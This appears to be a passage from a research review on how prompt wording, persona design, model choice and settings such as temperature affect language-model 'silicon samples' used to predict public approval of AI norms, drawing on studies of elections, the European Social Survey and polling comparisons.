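Rewording a statement typically changed its predicted approval by 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the model and the type of rewording. Repeating an identical prompt usually changed the answer less than this. Switching to a different policy changed it by 1.0 to 2.3 points, so rewording had about a quarter to two-thirds of the effect of switching policies. Phrases such as "make a request for" had the least effect, and "It is … that" had the most.

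Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the model the rewording takes effect. They ran the reworded statement through the model again, replacing the internal values at one layer with those from the original statement. Replacing the output of a middle or late layer, at the last position before the answer, did the most to restore the original rating. This shows where an intervention can undo the effect, though the effect may begin earlier.

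Rewording the instructions around a statement seems to matter less than rewording the statement itself. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families several versions of questions about politics and values, and measured the share of versions that produced a model's most common answer. The share was 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.917 when they added spelling mistakes and 0.933 when they replaced some words with near-synonyms. Changing the order of the answers reduced it to 0.328.

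A consistency score of 0.888 does not show whether the answers that changed moved in the same direction. In a silicon sample of 1,000, the changed answers, about 110 of them, might cancel out completely, or they might all be new approvals. Consistency scores are therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of the shared shift.

### Small edits that change the meaning

A model's predictions could stay the same under every paraphrase and still be bad, because they might also stay the same when the wording changes in ways that matter to people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this with short moral scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. In earlier work with 464 such scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well because the scenarios resembled text in their training data.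 They changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, in each of 30 scenarios so that the sentence looked similar but meant something else.

They recruited 400 people in the US, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets. Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. These are some of the average ratings:

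| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Took a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win → ran on the course | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
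| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The models' correlations with people were 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. In the prisoner scenario, which is probably the most relevant to public policy, anyone relying on GPT-4o-mini would have predicted strong support for a campaign that people, on average, considered unethical.

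Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording, not similar meaning. The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models, whose ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. For Llama and Centaur the correlations were 0.80 and 0.83, and the difference from people was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Those two models did react to the edits, but often to different ones than people did. Centaur's extra training on human responses made little difference.

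The instructions warned both people and models that odd words were not errors, which weakens the objection that a sensible reader would correct "shave" to "shame". A better objection is that several of the edited scenarios are absurd, such as one in which a person closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios than about the originals, so their average is a less certain target. All four models are also well behind today's best, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer of the classic mistakes with negations and opposites.

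Negations and opposites are the edits most likely to matter for AI norms, since many proposals differ only in a "not". Huang and colleagues tested them on the same policy statements by changing "should be able to request" to "should not be able to request" or "should be unable to request" and checking whether the model's position reversed. Sometimes the model clearly agreed with both versions or clearly disagreed with both. Among pairs in which both answers were clear, the highest rate of inconsistent answers for any type of rewording was 27.0% for Gemma-3-4B, 19.0% for Gemma-3-12B, 23.0% for Qwen3-4B and 14.3% for Qwen3-14B. Negations and opposites caused more inconsistency than the rewordings that kept the meaning.

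The larger models did better, but they also gave fewer clear answers, so some of the improvement may come from answering nearer the middle of the scale. The figures also have no human baseline, which matters because some people will also agree with a statement and later with its opposite.

### Wording effects in people and in models

People's answers depend on wording, so a perfect prediction would sometimes change when the wording does. For example, people are more willing to say that a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. A norm that governments should not allow chatbots to pose as humans might therefore be more popular with people than a norm that they should forbid it. People also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, which is called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* illustrates this with the question "Is the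 weather good?", which can get a different response from "Is the weather good or bad?"

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* tested whether models show the same response biases as people when survey questions are reworded. It tested nine models, including several from the Llama 2 series and some from OpenAI, on five biases known from human surveys and on three changes, such as typing errors, that do not affect people's answers. Every model behaved unlike people. The differences included significant changes in the opposite direction to the human bias and significant changes in response to typing errors and similar noise. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it separates wording changes that should affect a model's answers from those that should not.

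*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports a larger test of nine models, using ten types of prompt change and more than 167,000 simulated interviews based on the World Values Survey. According to a summary in *QSTN* (2025), paraphrasing the questions or adding typing errors disrupted responses more than swapping letters within a word. Larger models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more stable, but none was completely stable.

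Evidence on newer models is thinner. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. They wrote the prompts in two styles, a casual one that addressed the model as "you" and a formal one that resembled a survey record. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal style raised the agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions and individual people's answers, but moved the model's overall distribution of answers further from the real one. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did not show this combination. The formal prompts also presented the personal details as a list, and a follow-up analysis linked the gain in agreement mainly to the list rather than the formal tone.

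## How does the description of the person change the answer?

Both the content and the layout of personal details can affect predicted approval. A prompt writer decides which facts about a participant to include in the persona, how many to include, and whether a language model may invent some of them. Adding detail does not reliably improve predictions, and invented detail has made some of them much worse.

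### From census facts to a life story

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, sort personas into four levels, each with more model-written material than the one before. An invented woman from Ohio might look like this:

| Level | Example | Where the added detail comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Census facts | Age 47, female, white, Ohio | Census data |
| Objective profile | Adds: some college, office job, income of $52,000, divorced, private health insurance | A model chooses, mostly from fixed lists |
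| Subjective profile | Adds: agreeableness 4.2, moderate, Independent, Methodist, gardens at weekends | A model chooses or writes |
| Life story | "She is proud of having raised two sons on her own in Dayton, and half the street comes to her Sunday dinners." | A model writes freely from the census facts |

Li and colleagues call these meta, objective tabular, subjective tabular and descriptive personas.

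Researchers let models fill in the rest because real data rarely describe whole people. Census tables often give totals for one attribute at a time, and combining them at random can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. Surveys that also record beliefs and habits are expensive and raise privacy problems. A model can write a coherent persona in seconds, but a set of believable personas can still be an unrealistic sample, for example if the model gives 60% of them a university degree.

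Some methods match invented life stories to real respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes one in which a model writes 400 life stories in reply to "Tell me about yourself" and then fills in a demographic questionnaire as each narrator. The researchers pair the stories with real respondents to get the best overall demographic match, but the rest of each story is still invented.

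### The simulated elections

Li and colleagues generated about a million personas with six open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. For each US state, they drew 1,000 combinations of age, sex and race from census data and had the models expand them to the other levels. A model then received each persona with a multiple-choice question about the election and had to pick an answer, which the researchers counted as a vote.

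In the main simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as them. Personas built only from census facts came closest to the real results. As the model wrote more of the detail, the simulated electorate moved further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state, whereas Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 in the real election.

Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted in the same direction, even though the models' training data presumably included the results. Li and colleagues also tried several prompts meant to keep the model neutral, but the prompts made no substantial difference.

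Census samples include people who would not have voted, and the prompt made all of them choose, so even perfectly accurate simulated respondents might not have matched the real result. This does not explain the drift, because all four levels start from the same census data.

### The same personas on other models

The drift could come from the model that writes the personas or from the model that answers as them. To check, Li and colleagues ran each set of personas on all the other models. They scored the results as 1 minus the distance between simulated and real support. With two candidates, that distance is the gap in vote share, so a simulated 60% against a real 48% would score 0.88. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and a different one voted, which suggests that the written details are a source of it.

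Li and colleagues call the bias universal, but their appendix includes an exception. Yi-34B, a chat model not among the six, leaned strongly to the right when they used it to simulate the 2020 election. Invented detail may therefore push results in different directions depending on the model.

Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, also tested this with a newer model. They took personas for nine states from the same collection, in which Llama 3.1 70B had written the added details, and had GPT-4.1 vote as them in the 2024 election. With census facts alone, GPT-4.1 got the winner right in eight states, all but Nevada. With objective profiles, it got five right, and the Democratic share was higher in all nine.

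An objective profile contains facts such as income, education and occupation, but no opinions. So the drift can occur without a model inventing liberal beliefs. The model may only need to invent too many people with the jobs and education that GPT-4.1 associates with voting Democratic.

Given the census facts, GPT-4.1 predicted vote shares much less accurately than winners. It gave Kamala Harris 98.2% of the vote in California and Trump none, when the real figures were 58.7% and 38.5%. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with 83% of Black voters in reality. With so little information about each person, the model seems to have given nearly everyone in a group that group's most typical vote. Pew Research Center also noted in May 2026 that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

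A prediction of this kind might correctly show that a majority approves of an AI norm but be wrong about whether the norm meets a higher approval threshold. If a norm needed two-thirds support, actual approval of 59% would fall short, but a predicted 98% would pass.

### What models put into a persona

Li and colleagues also found that an automatic sentiment tool rated personas as more positive and more subjective when they contained more model-written detail. Life stories often included words such as "proud", "love", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship or bad experiences. Such personas could make predictions too optimistic about norms that mainly protect people in difficulty, though nobody has tested this on AI norms.

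The subjective profiles can bias the results more directly, because their template has fields for ideology and party that the model fills in. If it makes too many people Democrats, that largely determines the election result it predicts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the objective profiles have no such fields and also moved GPT-4.1's results to the left.

The shift also appeared outside elections. On 20 other questions, personas with more model-written detail more often preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper, less green one, valued the humanities over science and engineering, and chose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so the results show that the simulated public's answers changed, but not how far they were from the real public's.

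### Fourteen thousand people described by their own answers

A persona can also distort predicted opinions when every detail in it is true. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) selected 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each person using 31 of their own survey answers: their country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values. A typical line reads "Caring for nature and the environment: Like me". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as each person, about topics such as trust, immigration and climate change.

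The 31 attributes explained only 19% of the variation in real people's answers, since people with similar profiles often disagree. In the simulated answers, the persona explained an amount of variation equal to 62% of all the human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than the same attributes determine a real person's answer.

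The models were still poor at predicting individuals. Their answers correlated at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the person described. An ordinary regression on the same 31 attributes, fitted to other people's real answers, reached 0.44.

Suchecki and Florès measured how much each attribute mattered using Shapley values, which average how much each one improves a prediction when the attributes are added in different orders. The models' answers depended heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% of the predictable part of people's answers. The country people lived in mattered more to their answers, at 32%. On whether the government should reduce income differences, a belief in equal treatment accounted for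 67% for GPT-5-mini and 14% for people.

The choice of attributes has a lot of influence over predicted approval. The sample persona in the paper is a Polish woman who says it is very much like her to make her own decisions and be free, and like her to want a strong government that ensures safety. Suppose a norm required companies to get a government licence before releasing a powerful AI system. A persona that mentioned only her love of freedom would probably lead to lower predicted approval than one that mentioned only her wish for a strong government, even though both would be accurate.

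The design may have exaggerated the influence of values, because they always came last in the persona, right before the question. The prompt also told the models to answer as a "consumer", an odd role for questions about politics. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but these results don't favor the product.

### Removing the most important attributes

Suchecki and Florès then used GPT-5-mini and 1,000 of the personas to test removing the three attributes that had mattered most for each question. In one version they deleted the three lines, and in another they kept the labels but replaced the answers with "not recorded".

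| Persona | Variation explained by the persona (all human variation = 1) | Average share choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 attributes | 0.427 | 45.1% |
| Three attributes deleted | 0.230 | 55.0% |
| Three attributes "not recorded" | 0.219 | 54.8% |

The two versions had nearly the same effect, so losing the information mattered much more than shortening the prompt. With the three lines deleted, 52.9% of answers changed. Part of that is noise, since 29.5% of answers also differed when Suchecki and Florès sent GPT-5-mini the same prompt twice.

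After the researchers removed three of the 31 attributes from the prompt, the remaining 28 partly compensated for the loss. The variation these 28 could explain rose from 0.184 to 0.230, although the answers varied less overall. In an earlier run, the researchers removed only the most important attribute, and the second-ranked attribute took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

The effect of removing income, health and main activity from the persona varied a lot by question. The persona explained about nine-tenths less of the variation in life satisfaction. It explained about a fifth to a quarter more of the variation in answers on whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, and a taste for new experiences became the strongest predictor of those answers.

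On average, more of GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents gave the most common answer when the model had less information about them. Because missing information didn't make the answers more scattered, someone who sees only the predicted approval of an AI norm can't tell whether the personas left out what mattered most to participants.

### Five dimensions of opinion instead of ten

Suchecki and Florès also measured how far the answers to different questions moved together. They calculated the participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent patterns a set of answers contains:

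$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the 15 questions. Each gives the amount of variation along one pattern of answers. The ratio would be 15 if the questions were all uncorrelated and 1 if they were all perfectly correlated. The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

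The ratio is easier to interpret in terms of correlations. The eigenvalues add up to 15, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the table, so

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{15}{1+14\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different questions. A ratio of 9.67 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.20. The models' ratios correspond to about 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Knowing a simulated respondent's answer to one question thus reveals more about the next answer than it would for a real person.

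This matters when a process considers several AI norms together. If half of the public approves each of two norms, 30% of people approve both when the correlation is 0.20, and about 34% do when it is 0.38. Over many norms, the simulated public would look more like a few groups, each with a fixed set of opinions. A process that tries to give each segment of the public its own statement, as in *Generative Social Choice*, could then miss people with unusual combinations of views, such as those who want strict privacy rules but few limits on what a chatbot may say.

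Errors on different norms may also not be independent. If predictions for five norms all depend on the description's line about following rules, adding or removing that line could change all five.

### Personas do not remove a shared shift

Even when every persona included 31 true attributes, the average simulated answer typically differed from the average human answer by 0.44 standard deviations of the human answers for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Both models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. They overestimated people's interest in politics, worry about climate change and support for income redistribution. On interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of human answers.

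If opinions on a norm followed a bell curve and half the public approved, a shared shift of half a standard deviation would raise approval to 69%. Both models often erred in the same direction, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a prediction is right.

### When a persona improves the match

Personas do help in some tests. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* compares several ways of choosing five attributes for a persona. It uses 20 questions from each of four surveys from the US and Germany, and tests six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It measures the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers.

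On average, prompts with a persona gave better predictions than prompts without one, however the researchers chose the persona's attributes. Predictions were most accurate when the researchers used the attributes that correlated most strongly with the target question in real survey data. Asking a language model to choose the five attributes worked less well. The models' choices also varied between runs. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent model, chose its most common attribute in only about 58% of runs. A prompt writer who lets a model choose the attributes may therefore get a different persona each time.

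The gain was largest on questions that divide people. Part of this may come from the variety of the personas rather than the facts in them. Without a persona, the model receives the same prompt every time and tends to repeat one answer, which poorly matches a divided public. Any set of varied personas would spread the answers out. The researchers did not test randomly chosen attributes, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from variety alone. But well-chosen attributes did better than badly chosen ones, so relevance must account for some of it.

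Choosing attributes by correlation also requires real answers to the target question or a very similar one. For a newly drafted AI norm, someone would first have to survey a small sample of people.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found almost no benefit when they scored individual answers instead of distributions. They put 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey to two small models, with and without a persona of up to eight demographic facts. The share of exact matches changed as follows:

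| Group | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.0% → 36.6% | 39.1% → 39.8% |
| Lower education | 32.9% → 36.2% | 33.7% → 36.1% |
| Higher education | 38.4% → 37.5% | 41.3% → 41.3% |
| Low income | 34.7% → 36.6% | 36.9% → 38.5% |
| Unemployed | 34.7% → 36.5% | 36.9% → 39.2% |
| Black | 33.7% → 33.9% | 35.2% → 36.8% |
| White | 38.0% → 37.3% | 40.3% → 40.7% |
| Buddhist | 34.7% → 36.0% | 40.9% → 38.3% |

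None of these differences is statistically significant, and some groups are small (45 people had lower education and 27 were Buddhist). Still, the gains for people with less education, low incomes or no job appear in both models. Without a persona, the models matched these groups' answers less often than average, perhaps because the models' default answers resemble those of better-educated people. A persona would then have more errors to correct. The clearest loss was among people who had never had a job, for whom Llama's matches fell from 39.2% to 30.6%.

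Results barely changed on most questions, and a few questions accounted for most of the overall change. For example, the persona increased both models' exact matches on confidence in the United Nations. Both models are small and Llama-2 is old, but the modest overall effect is consistent with the Dutch panel, where 34 background facts raised GPT-5.4's exact matches by only about three points.

Relevant beliefs helped prediction more than demographic facts did. Li and Yao had GPT-4.1 predict how 100 Americans would answer four health questions, first with 33 mostly demographic facts about each person and then with 30 more about their health habits and beliefs. All the facts came from real survey answers.

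| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Do the benefits of childhood vaccines outweigh the risks? | 89% | 94% |
| Do the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines outweigh the risks? | 82% | 88% |
| Should parents be able to refuse vaccines for their children? | 75% | 81% |
| Are medical treatments worth the costs? | 59% | 75% |

The added beliefs helped most on the last question, where the public was almost evenly split. On childhood vaccines, about 90% of people gave the same answer, so a model could score about 90% by predicting that answer for everyone. The exact gains are uncertain with 100 people, but it is plausible that a persona helps most when people disagree and the persona includes information about why.

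### Relevance matters more than length

The choice of attributes and the use of invented detail affect results more than the length of the persona does. In Li and Yao's tests, people's actual beliefs about health helped GPT-4.1, while another model's guesses about their income and occupation led it to wrong predictions. Adding more true facts can improve accuracy very little. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies of "digital twins", simulated respondents built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for versions with only demographic facts.

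Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, found a similar limit on the variety of opinions. Seven models answered 100 open questions, some about AI ethics, as the same 20 people, each described at four levels of detail. The shortest persona was one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", and the longest added a biography of about 150 words. On most models, the single sentence produced most of the increase in variety. Adding name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety on three of the seven. Adding education, income, religion and politics made almost no difference, and adding the biography increased variety slightly. Yao did not compare the opinions with those of real people, so the study does not show whether more varied answers are more accurate.

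Models can also infer personas from real behaviour instead of inventing them. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested this with anonymised public data from various sources. Personas from data on unrelated subjects rarely did better than basic demographic facts, largely because the people in the data differed from the people in the survey. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers assigned the personas to the right demographic groups. Personas inferred from earlier answers to the same survey also worked better on new questions as the number of those answers grew.

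## How much depends on the choice of model and settings?

Switching models or changing one setting can produce very different results, even when the wording and personas stay the same. In Helm and Priebe's study, even the choice between sneakers and boots sometimes depended on the model. The most thorough evidence comes from *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, in which Cummins (2025) simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. The real correlation between two of their attitudes was 0.26, but the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

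### Temperature and reasoning effort

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Before each token, the model gives every candidate $r$ a score $z_r$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_r(T)=\frac{e^{z_r/T}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/T}}$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely, and a higher one brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the model takes the most probable token instead.

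This can change a count of approvals. Take an invented silicon sample of 100 in which, at a temperature of 1, 60 simulated respondents approve of an AI norm with a probability of 55% and the other 40 with a probability of 10%:

| Temperature | Approval among the 60 | Approval among the 40 | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 36% |
| 1 | 55% | 10% | 37% |
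| 1.5 | 53% | 19% | 40% |

The norm has a majority only at a temperature of 0, where a slight leaning towards approval counts as full approval. The expected rating that Fish and colleagues used avoids this problem because it averages all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one.

Reasoning models work through a question in writing before they answer, and many have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they write. Cummins set it to low or high for four OpenAI models and varied the temperature for the other models.

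### Simulating 85 people in 252 ways

Cummins chose the 85 people from a large psychology dataset because they had completed two scales and a demographic questionnaire. One scale measures belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve, with six statements rated from 1 to 6. On the other, people rate their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

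The configurations combined four choices:

- The model: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, or a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model, R1.
- The setting: a temperature of 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 for five of the models, and low or high reasoning effort for the other four.
- The persona: nothing, age and gender only, or an extensive demographic profile.
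- The presentation: all eight questions in one prompt, one prompt per scale, or one prompt per question.

The models and settings give 28 combinations (5 × 4 + 4 × 2), and three personas and three presentations bring the total to 252. Cummins compared each simulated sample with the real people in three ways:

| Measure | Real people | Simulated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between real and predicted rankings of the 85 people | 1 would be perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 (just world); −0.29 to 0.22 (gut feelings) |
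| Distance between real and simulated distributions of scores | 0.05 and 0.03 between random halves of the sample | 0.19 (just world) and 0.07 (gut feelings) on average |
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

The rankings were poor in every configuration. Rankings this poor would be a serious problem for a process like that of Fish and colleagues, although these personas contained none of the participants' own words.

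The distance between the simulated and real distributions is more relevant to a count of approvals. It is the average amount that simulated answers would have to move, as a fraction of the scale, for the two distributions to match. For belief in a just world, the middle 95% of configurations had distances from 0.04 to 0.36. Depending on the configuration, a prompt writer could therefore come as close as a second sample of real people would, or miss by more than a third of the scale.

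The correlation between the two scales averaged 0.21 over all configurations, close to the real correlation of 0.26. But the correlations from individual configurations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so someone who runs only one may get a result far from the average.

### Changing only the temperature

The most accurate estimate of that correlation, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, with the extensive profile and one question per prompt. Cummins also ran this configuration at the three other temperatures:

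| Temperature | Simulated correlation | Error (real correlation 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 | −0.44 |

The estimates follow no trend with temperature, so a prompt writer could not have found the best setting by steadily raising or lowering it. Some of the variation is probably noise. A correlation calculated from 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1, which could explain the gap between 0.17 and 0.24. Chance is less likely to explain the fall from 0.24 to −0.18, which would change a published result from a modest positive relationship to a negative one.

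### Why no configuration was best on every measure

A simulated sample can do well on one measure and badly on another. Shifting every score by the same amount distorts the distribution but not the ranking, while giving the right set of scores to the wrong people distorts the ranking but not the distribution. A model could also get each scale roughly right but overstate the correlation between them.

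Cummins found little consistency across the 232 configurations with complete results. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on one scale tended to do so on the other, but the correlation was only 0.25. How well a configuration matched the distribution on one scale did not reliably predict how well it matched the distribution on the other (correlation 0.12, not significant). Configurations that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world even tended to make larger errors in the relationship between the scales (correlation 0.24).

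The personas may explain this trade-off. Rankings were generally better with the extensive profile, which makes sense because a model needs information about people to tell them apart. But with that much information, the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found could link the two scales too closely, for example if a model relies on political identity to answer both.

Cummins also tested which choices predicted accuracy on five outcomes. The amount of demographic information was related to four of them. Using a reasoning model was related to how well the distributions matched on both scales, while how the questions were presented was related to the match on gut feelings only. The tests did not compare low with high reasoning effort, so the separate effect of reasoning effort is unclear.

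### Is the human sample too small?

The main objection to the first study is that 85 people are too few to say which configurations were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the real correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.45. To address this, Cummins split the 85 people into random halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 when the simulated samples predicted the same halves. By this measure, a typical simulation did about as well as a survey of another 42 people.

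This is a fair point against calling any one configuration bad, but it doesn't explain why the configurations give such different results, since they all simulate the same 85 people. Surveying thousands more people would make the real correlation more precise, but it wouldn't bring the simulated values of −0.40 and 0.78 any closer together.

Randomness in the models' replies could also have caused the spread, so Cummins looked separately at the configurations with a temperature of 0, where there is very little randomness. The 31 usable ones still covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Chance variation between samples of 85 would, on its own, produce a standard deviation of about 0.1.

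The most extreme results may still overstate the problem somewhat. At a temperature of 0, simulated respondents with the same persona give the same answer, so a correlation can depend on the few who differ from the rest. In some configurations all the respondents gave identical answers, so Cummins could not calculate a correlation. A prompt writer would probably notice that and choose different settings.

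A configuration can also easily look good in the split-half comparison. In 99.7% of splits, at least one configuration predicted one half of the people better than the other half did, although on average only 45.4% of configurations did so. GPT-5 nano with high reasoning effort and no persona was the most successful, predicting better than the real people in 89% of splits. It had no information about any of the 85 people, so it can't have succeeded by simulating them individually.

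### A well-known result under 66 configurations

For the second study, Cummins returned to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023), one of the most cited papers on silicon samples. In one of its experiments, GPT-3 received facts about a respondent in the 2016 American National Election Studies, such as age, church attendance, ideology and vote, and had to predict one that was missing.

Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of facts was associated, first in the real data and then with the model's predictions. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The real and simulated values correlated at 0.72, so pairs that were strongly associated in the real data were mostly strongly associated in the simulation too.

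Cummins repeated the task with 500 of the respondents and four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3. The prompts presented the facts as an interview, a narrative or a bulleted list, and included either all the remaining facts or a shorter set without most of the political ones. Each model was run at either three temperatures or two levels of reasoning effort, which made 66 configurations in total.

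Thirteen of the 66 configurations did not produce enough usable answers, in some cases because the model refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. In the other 53, the correlation with the real associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Depending on the configuration, a researcher using a defensible method could have reported that silicon samples reproduce American political attitudes well or that they barely do. When Cummins left out gender, age and race, all 66 were usable and the range was even wider, from 0.01 to 0.86.

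The highest correlation, 0.84, is less impressive because it came from a configuration with fewer than 100 simulated respondents who had a full set of answers. The number of such respondents varied from 6 to 500 across configurations. Among configurations with at least 100 of them, correlations still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, so small samples do not account for most of the spread.

No prompt style was clearly best. Of the ten configurations with the highest correlations, six used the narrative, two the interview and two the bullet points, and half used the shorter set of facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information at a temperature of 1.5 did best here, but the equivalent configuration ranked at the 27th percentile in the first study, when Cummins scored the relationship between the two scales. Doing well on one task is therefore weak evidence that a configuration will do well on another, such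 as predicting approval of AI norms.

### Picking a configuration with real answers

A prompt writer could try to get around this by testing many configurations against real answers and keeping the best one. Cummins tried this in both studies, choosing the best configuration on half of the people and testing it on the other half:

| Study | Chosen configuration | Result in the first half | Result in the second half |
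|---|---|---|---|
| 85 people, two scales | o4-mini, low reasoning effort, one prompt per scale | Error of 0.003 | Error of 0.381 |
| 500 people, political facts | GPT-3.5 Turbo, temperature 1.5, narrative, full information | Correlation of 0.877 | Correlation of 0.804 |

In the first study, the near-perfect match was mostly luck. The real correlation was 0.165 in the first half and 0.357 in the second, so a configuration that fitted the first half almost exactly would miss the second unless its estimate also rose. Instead, its estimate fell to −0.02. The chosen configuration generalized much better in the second study, which had more people and a target made up of many associations instead of one.

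### How much the share of approvals varies between models

Cummins measured rankings, distributions and associations, not approval percentages. Opinion polling offers more direct evidence on those. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a comparison by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight, who had several models simulate answers about approval of Donald Trump and party preference for Congress. Depending on the model, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by between 4 and 23 points.

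A 4-point error would matter only for an AI norm close to its approval threshold, but a 23-point error could turn 65% approval into 42%. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and the models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. People probably give that answer much more often when asked about AI norms they have never considered, so this error could be larger there.

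Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* notes that GPT-5 had brought only negligible gains in the company's first test. Verasight therefore told GPT-5 to reason step by step and gave it people's actual voting records and their real answers to a relevant attitude question. The model still didn't consistently reproduce the survey results, and the extra information sometimes made it less accurate.

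Verasight later tried to build the strongest simulation it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that this version recovered overall partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else. Most questions about AI norms would fall outside that set. Verasight calls such results "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

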